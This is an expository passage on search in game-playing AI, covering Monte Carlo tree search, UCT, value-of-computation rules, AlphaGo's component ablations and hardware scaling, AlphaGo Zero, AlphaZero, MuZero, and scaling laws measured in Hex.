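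Monte Carlo simulation avoids the need for such a function. The program plays many games from a position to the end, choosing moves for both sides partly at random, and counts how often each side wins. If Black wins 70 of 100 games from one position and 40 of 100 from another, the first is probably better for Black. The games are played poorly, but the rules of Go determine who won each one. Because the moves are partly random, the program also avoids making the same mistake in every simulation, as it would if it played in a fixed way.

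Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses these results to decide where to simulate next. It builds a tree in memory and repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. **Descent.** Starting from the present position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each position in the tree until it reaches the edge.
2. **Roll-out.** It plays the rest of the game with quick, partly random moves for both sides.
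3. **Update.** It adds the result to the record of every position it passed through in the tree, so a record of 9 wins in 12 becomes 10 in 13 after a win.
4. **Growth.** It adds the first new position of the roll-out to the tree.

Promising moves receive more simulations, so the tree grows deepest below them. The estimates also improve as the tree grows, because more of each simulated game follows moves that have done well.

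The score used in the descent has to balance moves with good results against moves that the program has hardly tried. The most common rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006. It gives each move the score

score = mean + c × √(ln N / n)

where "mean" is the move's average result so far, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant that the programmer chooses. The square root is a bonus for moves with few simulations. It shrinks as the program tries the move and grows slowly while the program tries others, so no move is dropped forever.

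Suppose a program has run 100 simulations from a position and c = 1. Move A averages 0.60 over 80 of them and move B averages 0.50 over 20. Since ln 100 is about 4.61, A scores 0.60 + √(4.61/80) = 0.84, and B scores 0.50 + √(4.61/20) = 0.98. The program examines B next, although A has the higher average. If B kept winning exactly half of its simulations, the program would simulate it 21 more times before A's score exceeded B's.

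The rule comes from the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines with unknown payouts while losing as little as possible. UCT treats each position in the tree as a separate bandit problem, with the possible moves as the machines. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of choosing a wrong move falls towards zero as the number of simulations grows.

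They also tested UCT on artificial game trees, including some with two moves per turn and a length of 20 turns. To find the correct move reliably, UCT needed about as many simulated games as alpha-beta needed final positions, and it could need fewer if a small error rate was acceptable. The work for both methods grew roughly with the square root of the size of the tree, so UCT did not remove the explosion described earlier. Another version was tested on the same games and differed mainly in dividing its simulations evenly among the moves. It kept making a significant share of wrong choices because its averages included many replies that no sensible opponent would play.

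### Computer Go from 2006 to 2015

Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Each rank of difference corresponds to one handicap stone, which the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. Professionals have a separate, higher dan scale. Before MCTS, Go programs had only reached a weak kyu rank after more than three decades of work. Gelly and colleagues report that by 2012, Go programs had reached a professional level on the small 9×9 board and a strong amateur dan level on the full 19×19 board.

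MoGo was the first Go program to reach dan level on the small board. *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) attributes this to two extensions of the basic algorithm. One, rapid action value estimation, pools the results of all simulations in which a player makes a given move, even later in the game. This lets the program roughly estimate the value of many moves from few simulations. Another program, Fuego, was the first to beat a 9-dan professional, the highest rank, in an even game on the small board.

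Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay by a programmer who rebuilt AlphaGo Zero, roughly compares the strength of Go programs. GnuGo, which used hand-written rules for situations such as invasions, captures and endgames, played better than about 25% of casual players. The MCTS programs reached about the 90th percentile. They tended to steer towards simple positions with large territories, where random games give accurate evaluations, and were weaker in sharp fights where one exact sequence decides the result. Programmers reduced this weakness by making the roll-outs more realistic, first with hand-written rules and then increasingly with patterns learned from data.

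MCTS changed how programs judged positions as well as how they searched, and the programs also used a lot of computing power to average out noise in the simulations. The jump in rank therefore doesn't show how much selective search helped on its own. The artificial game trees are better evidence that selection helped, although they are much simpler than Go.

Towards the end of this period, several groups trained convolutional networks to predict good moves. According to the same essay, early versions played at about the 75th percentile of human players without any search. Search and learned move prediction had each, largely separately, produced programs that played at the level of a decent amateur. In October 2015, AlphaGo combined the two and became the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap.

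### Whether MCTS is metareasoning

AlphaGo searched with a form of MCTS, and Russell described its selective look-ahead as metareasoning in the interview with Fridman. MCTS resembles metareasoning because it uses the results of past computations to choose the next one and spends little time on moves that look hopeless. But *Selecting Computations*, which Russell wrote with three co-authors, concludes that bandit rules such as the one in UCT are not approximate solutions to Russell and Wefald's problem.

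The objection is that a gambler loses money on every bad pull of a slot machine, while a program loses nothing when it loses a simulated game. A simulation takes the same computing time whether the move is good or bad, and only the move finally played affects the real game. A rule designed to win as many simulations as possible will therefore examine weak-looking moves too little.

Suppose move A's true win rate in simulations is 60%, move B's is 50%, and the program can run 1,000 simulations before it must choose. With c = 1, UCT would give about 810 to A and 190 to B, producing about 581 simulated wins, compared with 550 for an even split. A gambler who wants the most wins should therefore prefer the uneven split. But a Go player needs to identify the better move, and should prefer the even split because it reduces the chance that B ends up with the better average by luck from about 0.6%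 to less than 0.1%.

UCT also has no rule for when to stop. Bandit rules assume an endless series of trials, so a program that uses UCT needs a separate method for allotting its time. UCT alone would keep simulating even if there were only one legal move, whereas a program that calculated the value of computation would move immediately.

The objection applies most clearly to the choice at the top of the tree. Deeper in the tree, simulations are used to estimate how good a position is if both sides play well. Concentrating on the best moves helps there, because it brings the average result closer to the result of good play. Hay and colleagues had no better proposal than UCT for these positions.

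Tuisov partly reconciles the two approaches by deriving UCT from the value of computation through a series of approximations. He starts with how much a simulation is expected to improve the final choice of move. He then ignores any later simulations, as the myopic policy does. Next, he replaces the effect on the final choice with the effect on the choice at each position along the path. Finally, he replaces the expected improvement with an optimistic estimate of each move's value, which yields the UCT formula. These steps make the rule quick to compute, but they ignore how much the moves at the top of the tree differ and the chance that a change deep in the tree will affect them.

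Tuisov's framework covers any finite procedure whose internal steps matter only through the resources they use and the final answer. Alpha-beta also fits, so fitting the framework does not show that MCTS does anything special. The derivation comes with no experiments, but it does identify precisely what UCT neglects. A related result in the same preprint shows why the amount of information a program would gain is a poor substitute for the value of that information. Suppose that a program can learn the outcome of either a fair coin, where a wrong guess loses 1 point, or a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time, where a wrong guess loses 100. The fair coin provides about twice as much information, but learning its outcome saves only 0.5 points on average, while learning the biased coin's outcome saves 10.

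UCT is metareasoning in a loose sense, because it chooses computations only roughly and does not decide when to stop. Russell's description of AlphaGo is reasonable in that sense. AlphaGo's success did not confirm the 1989 theory, because UCT did not come from that theory and never calculates the value of a computation.

### Measured gains from better rules

If UCT optimizes the wrong objective, a program that corrects the objective should play better. Hay and colleagues tested this with a scheme that two of them, David Tolpin and Solomon Shimony, had proposed. The scheme uses an upper bound on the value of information to choose among the moves at the top of the tree and uses UCT everywhere below. It stops simulating when the bound falls below a threshold and saves the unused simulations for later moves.

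They built this into Pachi, a strong Go program, and played it against Pachi's ordinary UCT engine on the 9×9 board, with 1,000 games for each setting. The new version won most of the comparisons. It did best with 10,000 simulations per move, winning 64% of games, a lead of about 100 Elo points. The advantage was smaller with fewer simulations, when stopping early led to poor moves, and with more simulations, when saving some for later helped little. The gain was modest, and it came on a small board against an engine that was not Pachi's strongest. The researchers also chose the threshold by trying several values in the same kind of match. In simpler tests without a tree, where the program chose among 25 options with a fixed number of samples, the standard bandit rule was always considerably worse than the rules based on the value of information.

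Sezener and Dayan tried to remove the remaining short-sightedness. They point out that a player can think again after making a move, which makes some moves worth more than their current estimates. Suppose a player must choose between a room with two closed boxes and a room with five, where each box holds an unknown sum between 0 and 100 and every sum is equally likely. If the player must then take a box without looking inside, both rooms are worth 50 on average. If the player can look inside all the boxes first, the first room is worth about 67 and the second about 83. Their "static" value of a move corresponds to choosing blindly, and their "dynamic" value to looking first. If the program will do some further thinking, but not an unlimited amount, the true value of a move lies between the two.

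Sezener and Dayan used both values to direct the search near the top of the tree, again with UCT below. On artificial trees with 128 possible end points and at most 128 samples, the static version beat all the other methods, including UCT, when the values of the end points were correlated, and tied with a Bayesian variant of UCT when they were not. In peg solitaire on a 4×4 board, the static version was best with few simulations. With many simulations, the dynamic version tied for best with another established method. But these comparisons were based on the number of simulations, which leaves out the considerable computation needed to calculate each simulation's value. They concluded that their method may be worthwhile only where the simulations themselves take a lot of computation.

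In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman also argue for replacing UCT, which they consider unlikely to be the best choice for a program that must choose one action at a time.

DeepMind used a corrected objective in Gumbel MuZero, a 2022 version of MuZero. At the top of the tree, the program draws a limited set of candidate moves at random, favouring those that its policy network rates highly. It then divides its simulations among them by sequential halving, which is meant to find the best option by the end, regardless of how the simulated games go along the way. With 16 candidates and 64 simulations, it runs four rounds of 16 simulations, dropping the worse half of the candidates after each round. It tries all 16 candidates once, the remaining 8 twice each, the remaining 4 four times each and the last 2 eight times each, then plays the better of those two.

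Gumbel MuZero's designers reported that it matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari video games, and that it did much better than earlier versions when it could run only a few simulations per move. Misallocating simulations matters most when there are few of them, since a program with thousands can waste some with little effect. Gumbel MuZero still uses a number of simulations fixed in advance, so it takes as long to choose an obvious move as a difficult one.

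## AlphaGo

AlphaGo kept the Monte Carlo tree search of earlier Go programs and added two deep neural networks, a policy network to suggest moves and a value network to evaluate positions. DeepMind tested the program with parts removed and on machines of different sizes, and the results show fairly well how much each part contributed.

### The policy network

The policy network treats the board as a 19-by-19 picture and passes it through 13 convolutional layers, similar to those in AlexNet. The input has 48 numbers for each point on the board. Some give the colour of the stone there and how many turns ago a player placed it. Others come from hand-written Go calculations, such as how many stones a move there would capture. The match version had 192 filters per layer, which works out to about 3.9 million weights, far fewer than AlexNet.

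Silver and colleagues trained the network on 28.4 million positions from games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS, an internet Go server. Training raised the probability that the network assigned to the human player's move in each position. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). The most accurate version predicted 57.0% of human moves in new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other group.

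DeepMind then improved a copy of the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves more probable if it won and less probable if it lost. After a day and about 1.28 million games, it beat the original network more than 80% of the time. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi without any search, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

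However, AlphaGo used the original network to direct its search, because it worked better there than this stronger one. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play trains a network to pick the single best one. A search can correct a poor ranking of the candidates, but it will struggle to find a move to which the network assigns almost no probability.

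### The value network and the rollouts

The stronger policy network was still useful for producing examples for the value network. DeepMind had first tried to train the value network on the human games, but it memorised their results. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same winner, so the training set contained much less independent information than its size suggested. The squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. (With results of +1 and −1, a network that always answered 0 would have an error of 1.)

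DeepMind therefore had the stronger policy network play 30 million games against itself and took only one position from each. After a week of training on 50 GPUs, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network was no longer memorising much.

Like earlier programs, AlphaGo used rollouts, or quick simulated games. A simple formula chose their moves by adding up learned weights for small patterns of stones. It predicted only 24.2% of human moves, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. The value network was more accurate than the average of 100 such rollouts. It was nearly as accurate as rollouts played by the stronger policy network, while using 15,000 times less computation.

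### How the search uses the networks

At each position in the tree, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, and P is the probability the policy network gave the move. As in UCT, N is the number of simulations through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. With c = 1 and N = 100, three moves might score as follows.

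| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.60 | 80 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 15 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The program examines B next. UCT, which has no P in its formula, would give C the highest score (1.46, against 1.05 for B and 0.79 for A) because C has had the fewest simulations. AlphaGo rarely examines C because the policy network gives it a low probability.

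The policy network thus largely decides which moves the program examines. An untried move with a probability of 0.01 has a bonus of 0.1 after 100 simulations, while one with a probability of 0.0001 needs a million for the same bonus. But good results can outweigh a low probability. If C's first five simulations had averaged 0.70, its score would be 0.72 and the program would examine it next. The match version used c = 5 and scored results from −1 to 1, but the rule works the same way.

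When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. If the estimate is 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss (−1), the average is (0.4 − 1)/2 = −0.3. The program adds a new position to the tree only after about 40 simulations have reached it, so the slow policy network runs only on positions that the search visits repeatedly. A faster formula supplies temporary probabilities until the policy network has processed the position.

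When its search ended, AlphaGo played the move with the most simulations. It had rules for how long to search, which UCT lacks. It spent most of its time on the middle of the game, and it searched for longer if the move with the most simulations was not the one with the best average value. Extending the search in this case is a crude form of metareasoning, since the mismatch suggests that further search could change the choice. But AlphaGo did not calculate how much it could expect to gain from searching longer.

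### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues measured each part's contribution by running a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different parts removed. Each version had five seconds per move on a machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| No value network | 2,416 |
| No rollouts | 2,177 |
| No policy network | 2,077 |
| Search with the value network only | 1,655 |
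| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 |
| Search with rollouts only | 1,457 |

In the versions without the policy network, the formula that needed less computation directed the search instead. Crazy Stone, the strongest rival, was rated 1,929, and Pachi was rated 1,298. The complete program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even when Crazy Stone received four handicap stones.

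Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's Elo rating by 813 points, removing the rollouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. These losses can't be added together because each part's contribution depends on the others. For example, the policy network added 959 points to a search that used only rollouts, but 522 to one that used only the value network. Rollouts and the value network also worked better together than alone, probably because they made different mistakes. The value network estimated the result of strong play, while the rollouts calculated exact results of weaker play.

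Search was also very important. The policy network alone was 1,373 Elo points weaker than the complete program, and adding a search with rollouts, but no other deep network, made it 899 points stronger. Without search, the networks reached the level of weaker programs such as Pachi, not that of the best earlier programs, as the paper's summary claims. The policy network alone won 8% of its games against Crazy Stone. Judging by its results against the original, the version improved by self-play would have been roughly 240 points stronger, but still weaker than Crazy Stone.

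The ratings are approximate. They imply that the policy network alone should beat Pachi in 78% of games, but it won 55%.

Another test shows why a more accurate network can make a program weaker. A larger policy network predicted 55.9% of human moves. Averaging its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board raised this to 57.0%, but each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 7. Without search, averaging raised the network's win rate against AlphaGo's own policy network from 67% to 69%. Within AlphaGo's search, it lowered the win rate from 55% to 5%, because the slower evaluations left time for fewer simulations, and losing those hurt play much more than the extra accuracy helped.

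These results partly support Russell's explanation of AlphaGo's success. Learned evaluation and better guidance about which moves to examine both helped a great deal. But the policy network is a product of deep learning, so its 813 points reflect both deep learning and better-guided search. The tournament also didn't include a version that divided its search evenly among the moves, which would have measured the value of selective search more directly.

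### More processors, stronger play

DeepMind also tested how AlphaGo's strength depended on hardware, with two seconds per move.

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

AlphaGo gained nearly 1,000 Elo points from more hardware, without further training. More than half of this gain came from adding a second GPU, probably because one GPU could not keep up with requests from 40 parallel search threads. Going from 8 GPUs to 280, with 40 times as many CPUs, added only 278 points, or about 54 per doubling of the GPUs.

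*ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an independent rebuild of DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, reports a larger gain from more search, about 200 Elo points for each doubling of the simulations per move. The two figures measure different things. When many processors search at once, each has to start new simulations before the others have finished theirs. AlphaGo temporarily counted unfinished simulations as losses so that its processors would not all examine the same moves, but this made the search less accurate than running them one after another.

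### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015, the version with 176 GPUs played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the previous three European championships. AlphaGo won all five formal games, one by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. They also played five faster informal games, and Fan Hui won two of them. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did in its match against Kasparov, because it chose them more carefully and judged them more precisely.

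Lee Sedol of South Korea, a 9-dan professional with 18 world titles, was a much stronger opponent than Fan Hui. AlphaGo played him in Seoul in March 2016 (British Go Association, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*). By then, DeepMind had enlarged both networks and trained the value network on games that AlphaGo played using its search. This version ran on 48 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) gives it a rating of about 3,700, roughly 600 points above the version that beat Fan Hui.

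AlphaGo won the match 4–1, taking the first three games. In the third, its estimate of its chance of winning rose from 59% at move 28 to 84% at move 84, according to the University of Alberta's course notes, *AlphaGo*. The fifth game was closer. Rosen's *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go* reported that AlphaGo made a big mistake early on but recovered. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* announced that the $1 million prize would go to charities and Go organisations.

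AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game and Lee's move 78 in the fourth both became famous. Move 37 was so unusual that the Alberta notes call it "beyond human". In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) still credits it with demonstrating the potential of AI. IBTimes UK's *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo* reports that Google called move 78 "brilliant" and AlphaGo's reply a mistake. The Alberta notes add that AlphaGo had not predicted move 78 and was in trouble by move 85.

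Under the selection rule, a move to which the policy network assigns a low probability can still be chosen if its first simulations go well, as may have happened with move 37. But such moves get few simulations at first, so the program can miss a strong reply by its opponent if the network gives that reply a low probability. The records of the match do not establish that this caused the mistake at move 79.

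A program exactly as strong as Lee would win at least four of five games about 19% of the time, so the match alone is limited evidence that AlphaGo was stronger. Later results leave little doubt that AlphaGo had passed the best human players, since an improved version won 60 online games in a row against professionals and another beat Ke Jie 3–0.

### Brundage's adjustment for hardware, data and effort

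The day before the Lee match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) against attributing all of AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs to algorithmic progress, because some of it could come from more hardware, more data and a larger team. He still considered the program impressive, but thought its advance was somewhat less sudden than it looked.

Brundage pointed out that Crazy Stone used no GPUs and slightly fewer CPUs than the smallest AlphaGo, and that AlphaGo with one GPU would be only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, another leading program. In DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 252 points with one GPU, 809 with two and 961 with eight. These leads are approximate because AlphaGo had two seconds per move in the hardware study, while Crazy Stone had five in the main tournament. Brundage's comparison therefore depends heavily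 on the one-GPU version, the only one short of GPUs. The large cluster that played Fan Hui was only 250 points stronger than the machine with eight GPUs, so most of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone did not depend on the cluster.

The rollouts-only version is also evidence against a simple hardware explanation. It had 48 CPUs but was 472 points weaker than Crazy Stone, which had 32. AlphaGo needed its networks to overtake the older programs. DeepMind did not test Brundage's suggestion of running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's, so we don't know exactly how large the lead would have been on equal hardware.

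Training makes it even harder to credit the algorithm alone, because removing a network from AlphaGo also removes the computing power used to train it. The three training stages took about 29 days on 50 GPUs, or about four years on a single GPU, not counting the 30 million games played to train the value network. AlexNet had taken less than a week on two GPUs. Google's announcement of the program, *AlphaGo*, acknowledged that the project needed "a huge amount of computing power". The 813 points from the policy network are therefore the combined effect of its design, a large collection of games and three weeks of training.

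The ablations give little evidence of how much the human games contributed, because DeepMind did not retrain the program on fewer of them. The games also influenced more than the policy network. The self-play version started from the network trained on human games, then produced the examples used to train the value network. Brundage wrote that nobody would know how much AlphaGo depended on this data until DeepMind trained a version without it, which it later did with AlphaGo Zero.

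Brundage also objected that AlphaGo was less general than DeepMind claimed, because it used hand-made Go features and its designers were experts in the game. DeepMind's tests allow a partial check. With only the stones and the move history as its main inputs, the policy network predicted 54.7% of human moves, compared with 55.4% for the normal network. AlphaGo with this reduced network won 34% of games against the normal version, a loss of about 115 Elo points. The hand-made inputs to the policy network therefore helped, but were much less important than the network itself. The rollouts also used hand-designed types of pattern, and DeepMind did not test AlphaGo without them.

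The version of AlphaGo that beat all existing Go programs without rollouts still used tree search. Brundage was therefore wrong to write that AlphaGo beat them "even without MCTS". The policy network without search was much weaker than the program Crazy Stone.

Team size is harder to adjust for because testing the finished program can't measure its effect. Brundage put the AlphaGo team at 15 to 20 people, while one or two researchers at Facebook had built darkfmcts3, which also combined a deep network with MCTS. It improved by two or three dan ranks within months and reached 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen, which reportedly also used neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. As Brundage argued, these programs make AlphaGo look less like an isolated jump. They also show that a small team could make large gains with the same combination of methods, so AlphaGo's success was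 not simply a result of its larger team.

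## AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo's search found better moves than its networks suggested. In 2017 DeepMind began training the network on the moves its search found, so it no longer needed human games to learn from. AlphaGo Zero, the first program to learn this way from scratch, played only Go. Its successors, AlphaZero and MuZero, extended the method to other games.

### The self-play loop

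Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program with one network in place of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. The network sees only the stones on the board and the recent history of the game. It gives p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Starting from random weights, the program repeats four steps:

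1. At each move of a game against itself, it runs 1,600 simulations with nearly the same selection rule as AlphaGo. It plays no rollouts, so v alone evaluates each new position.
2. It records the share of simulations that each move received. These shares, written π, usually favour much stronger moves than p does, and the program uses them to choose its move.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. For each position, z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
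4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The new network then guides the next searches.

The loss for one position is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c × (sum of the squared weights)

where the sum Σ runs over the possible moves a. The first term is the squared error from AlphaGo's value network. The second is smallest when p equals π. The third, with c = 0.0001, discourages large weights, which makes memorising harder.

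Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and estimates the position at v = 0.2. The search runs 400 simulations on the first move, 1,040 on the second and 160 on the third, so π is 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10. If the player to move wins, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the second is about 1.12. Training therefore raises v and shifts probability towards the second move. If p matched π, the second term would drop to 0.86, its minimum for this position.

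The loop can start with an untrained network because the rules determine the result of every finished game. Near the end of a game, even a search with this network reaches some final positions and finds winning moves. The network learns to recognise those late positions as won or lost, and searches from slightly earlier positions can then rely on its estimates.

A program that learns only from itself could keep repeating the same few lines of play. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the root of the search tree and picks the first 30 moves of each game at random, in proportion to the search probabilities π. DeepMind also used a new network to generate games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one. An equally strong network would pass by luck about 2% of the time.

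### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0, running on 4 TPUs while the older version used 48. DeepMind then trained a network with twice as many blocks of layers for 40 days and 29 million games. The ratings below come from a tournament with five seconds per move.

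| Program | Hardware in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (won 60 online games in a row) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| Version that beat Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| Version that beat Fan Hui | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | not stated | 3,055 |

Without search, the network was only 89 Elo points weaker than the version that beat Fan Hui with a search on 176 GPUs. It had learned in training much of what a search would find. Yet search still added 2,130 points, more than the 1,373 that separated the complete AlphaGo of 2015 from its policy network. The 2,130 figure is uncertain because it implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. That is too rare to measure directly, so the estimate depends on results against opponents of intermediate strength.

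Brundage asked how much AlphaGo depended on human games. AlphaGo Zero also showed that they were unnecessary, but leaving them out explains little of the improvement. AlphaGo Master used the same learning loop and network design, but it started from human games and kept AlphaGo's hand-made features and rollouts. It was already 1,119 points above the version that beat Lee, and AlphaGo Zero added only another 327. Silver and colleagues also trained old and new network designs on the same set of self-play games. Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 points. Combining the policy and value networks added about another 600.

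A network of the same design, trained to copy human players, predicted 60.4% of their moves, more than any earlier network. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program beat the program using it within its first day of training. Accuracy at predicting human moves was therefore a poor guide to playing strength.

AlphaGo Zero played its matches on a single machine with 4 TPUs, but training took far more hardware. Playing 4.9 million training games in three days would have required about 1,500 such machines, if games lasted about 200 moves and each 0.4-second search ran on one machine.

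Independent replications show that the method is also easy to get wrong. Modern Descartes reports that much of the work of replicating AlphaGo Zero went into monitoring and inspection tools. The bugs included errors in scoring finished games, incomplete shuffling of the training data and mistakes in adding random noise.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in full in 2018, applied the same loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It beat Stockfish 8, then a leading chess program, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws, a score of 57% or a lead of about 50 Elo points. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million.

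Each AlphaZero evaluation was a pass through a large network on TPUs, whereas Stockfish applied hand-written rules on ordinary processor cores, so AlphaZero didn't necessarily use a thousand times less computation. Training also took a lot of computation, with about 5,000 TPUs generating games for nine hours. In 2020 Stockfish's developers gave it a small neural network to evaluate positions but kept its alpha-beta search, so the leading conventional program now relies on learned evaluation too. DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero's method to formal mathematics in AlphaProof.

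AlphaZero needs the exact rules of a game to work out the position that follows each move in its search. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, replaces the rules with three learned functions. The first turns the current position, or the last few frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third gives a policy and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a position. The search applies the second function repeatedly to look ahead, so it never needs to query the real game.

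During training, MuZero starts from a position and updates its hidden state for each of the next five actions actually played. Training adjusts all three functions together so that predicted rewards match the real rewards, predicted values match the later results, and predicted policies match those produced by the searches. The hidden state only has to contain whatever helps with those predictions, which need not include a picture of the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, did slightly better in Go, and set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari video games. It still had some help with the rules, because the real game determined which moves were legal at the top of the search tree and who had won.

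### What the search is for

Search can serve three purposes in these programs. During training, it chooses the moves in self-play, which determine the situations the network trains on, and it provides the improved policy that the network is trained to match. When the finished program plays, search improves its choice of moves. This distinction matters for forecasting because search used only during training does not increase the compute needed to run the finished program.

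In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick and colleagues (2021) separated these roles by removing planning from MuZero at different stages and testing the resulting versions on simulated movement tasks, Atari games and 9×9 Go. Planning helped most during learning, by providing better training targets and more useful experience. Shallow trees did as well as more elaborate search except in the most difficult reasoning tasks. Planning alone did not make a program cope well with situations unlike those in its training.

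DeepMind's own tests of MuZero fit this pattern. In Go, raising the time per move from 0.1 to 50 seconds added more than 1,000 Elo points. In Atari games, longer search helped only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations. MuZero played well there with a single simulation, which means simply following its policy network. DeepMind suggested that errors in the learned model limited the gains in Atari, and that the policy network had already learned most of what search could add. Mistakes matter more in Go, where one exact sequence of moves can decide a game and a network cannot have learned every such sequence.

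Chess gives a stronger example of a network learning the results of search. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss et al., 2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's scores for every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. Stockfish had spent 50 milliseconds scoring each move. The network played the move with the highest predicted score. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. It was also weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move.

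"Without search" describes only how this network plays. Search produced the roughly 15 billion scores in its training data, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years to compute, and the network learned to approximate them. Each move therefore takes less computation, but a forecast that counted only the computation during play would leave out most of the total.

### Scaling laws in Hex

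Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex's simple rules work on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the problem as well as the size of the network.

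Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots from different points in training. The networks ranged from one layer with one unit to eight layers with 1,024 units each. Training took about 500 GPU-hours. On each board size, every snapshot played 1,024 games against every other. The existing program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set perfect play at an Elo rating of zero and gave all weaker players negative ratings.

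For each board size, Jones then found the best rating that any model reached with a given amount of training compute. Between random play and perfect play, these results follow

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × b − 4,400

where C is the training compute in FLOP and b is the width of the board. Ten times the compute therefore adds about 500 points. One more row and column costs 430 points, and making up for that takes 10^(430/510), or about 7 times as much compute. Jones also fitted the formula on small boards only and used it to predict the larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error shrank exponentially as the fit included more board sizes.

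The formula can predict the compute needed for an 11×11 board, larger than any in the experiments. It gives 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP for perfect play on 9×9. Going up two board sizes, to 11×11, multiplies this by 49, to about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. Jones's fastest 9×9 model took just under three hours on one GPU to come within 50 points of perfect play, so an 11×11 model should take about six days at the same speed. With a tenth of that compute, it would be about 500 points short of perfect play and score about 5% against a perfect player.

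The prediction is sensitive to how Jones measured strength. As a check, he also rated every model only by its games against one top model. With those ratings, the fit implies that each step in board size requires nearly 10 times as much compute, rather than 7 times, which raises the estimate for 11×11 from six days to almost twelve. A small difference in a fitted slope changes a forecast more the further it extends beyond the data. Testing the prediction fully would also require a perfect player on 11×11, and MoHex does not play perfectly at that size.

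All these ratings used a search of 64 positions per move. Jones also varied the size of the search on the 9×9 board and found that ten times the training compute could replace about fifteen times the inference compute at the same strength. A model with a tenth of the training would therefore need to search about 960 positions per move to match one that searches 64. This substitution is possible only until the search is down to a single position.

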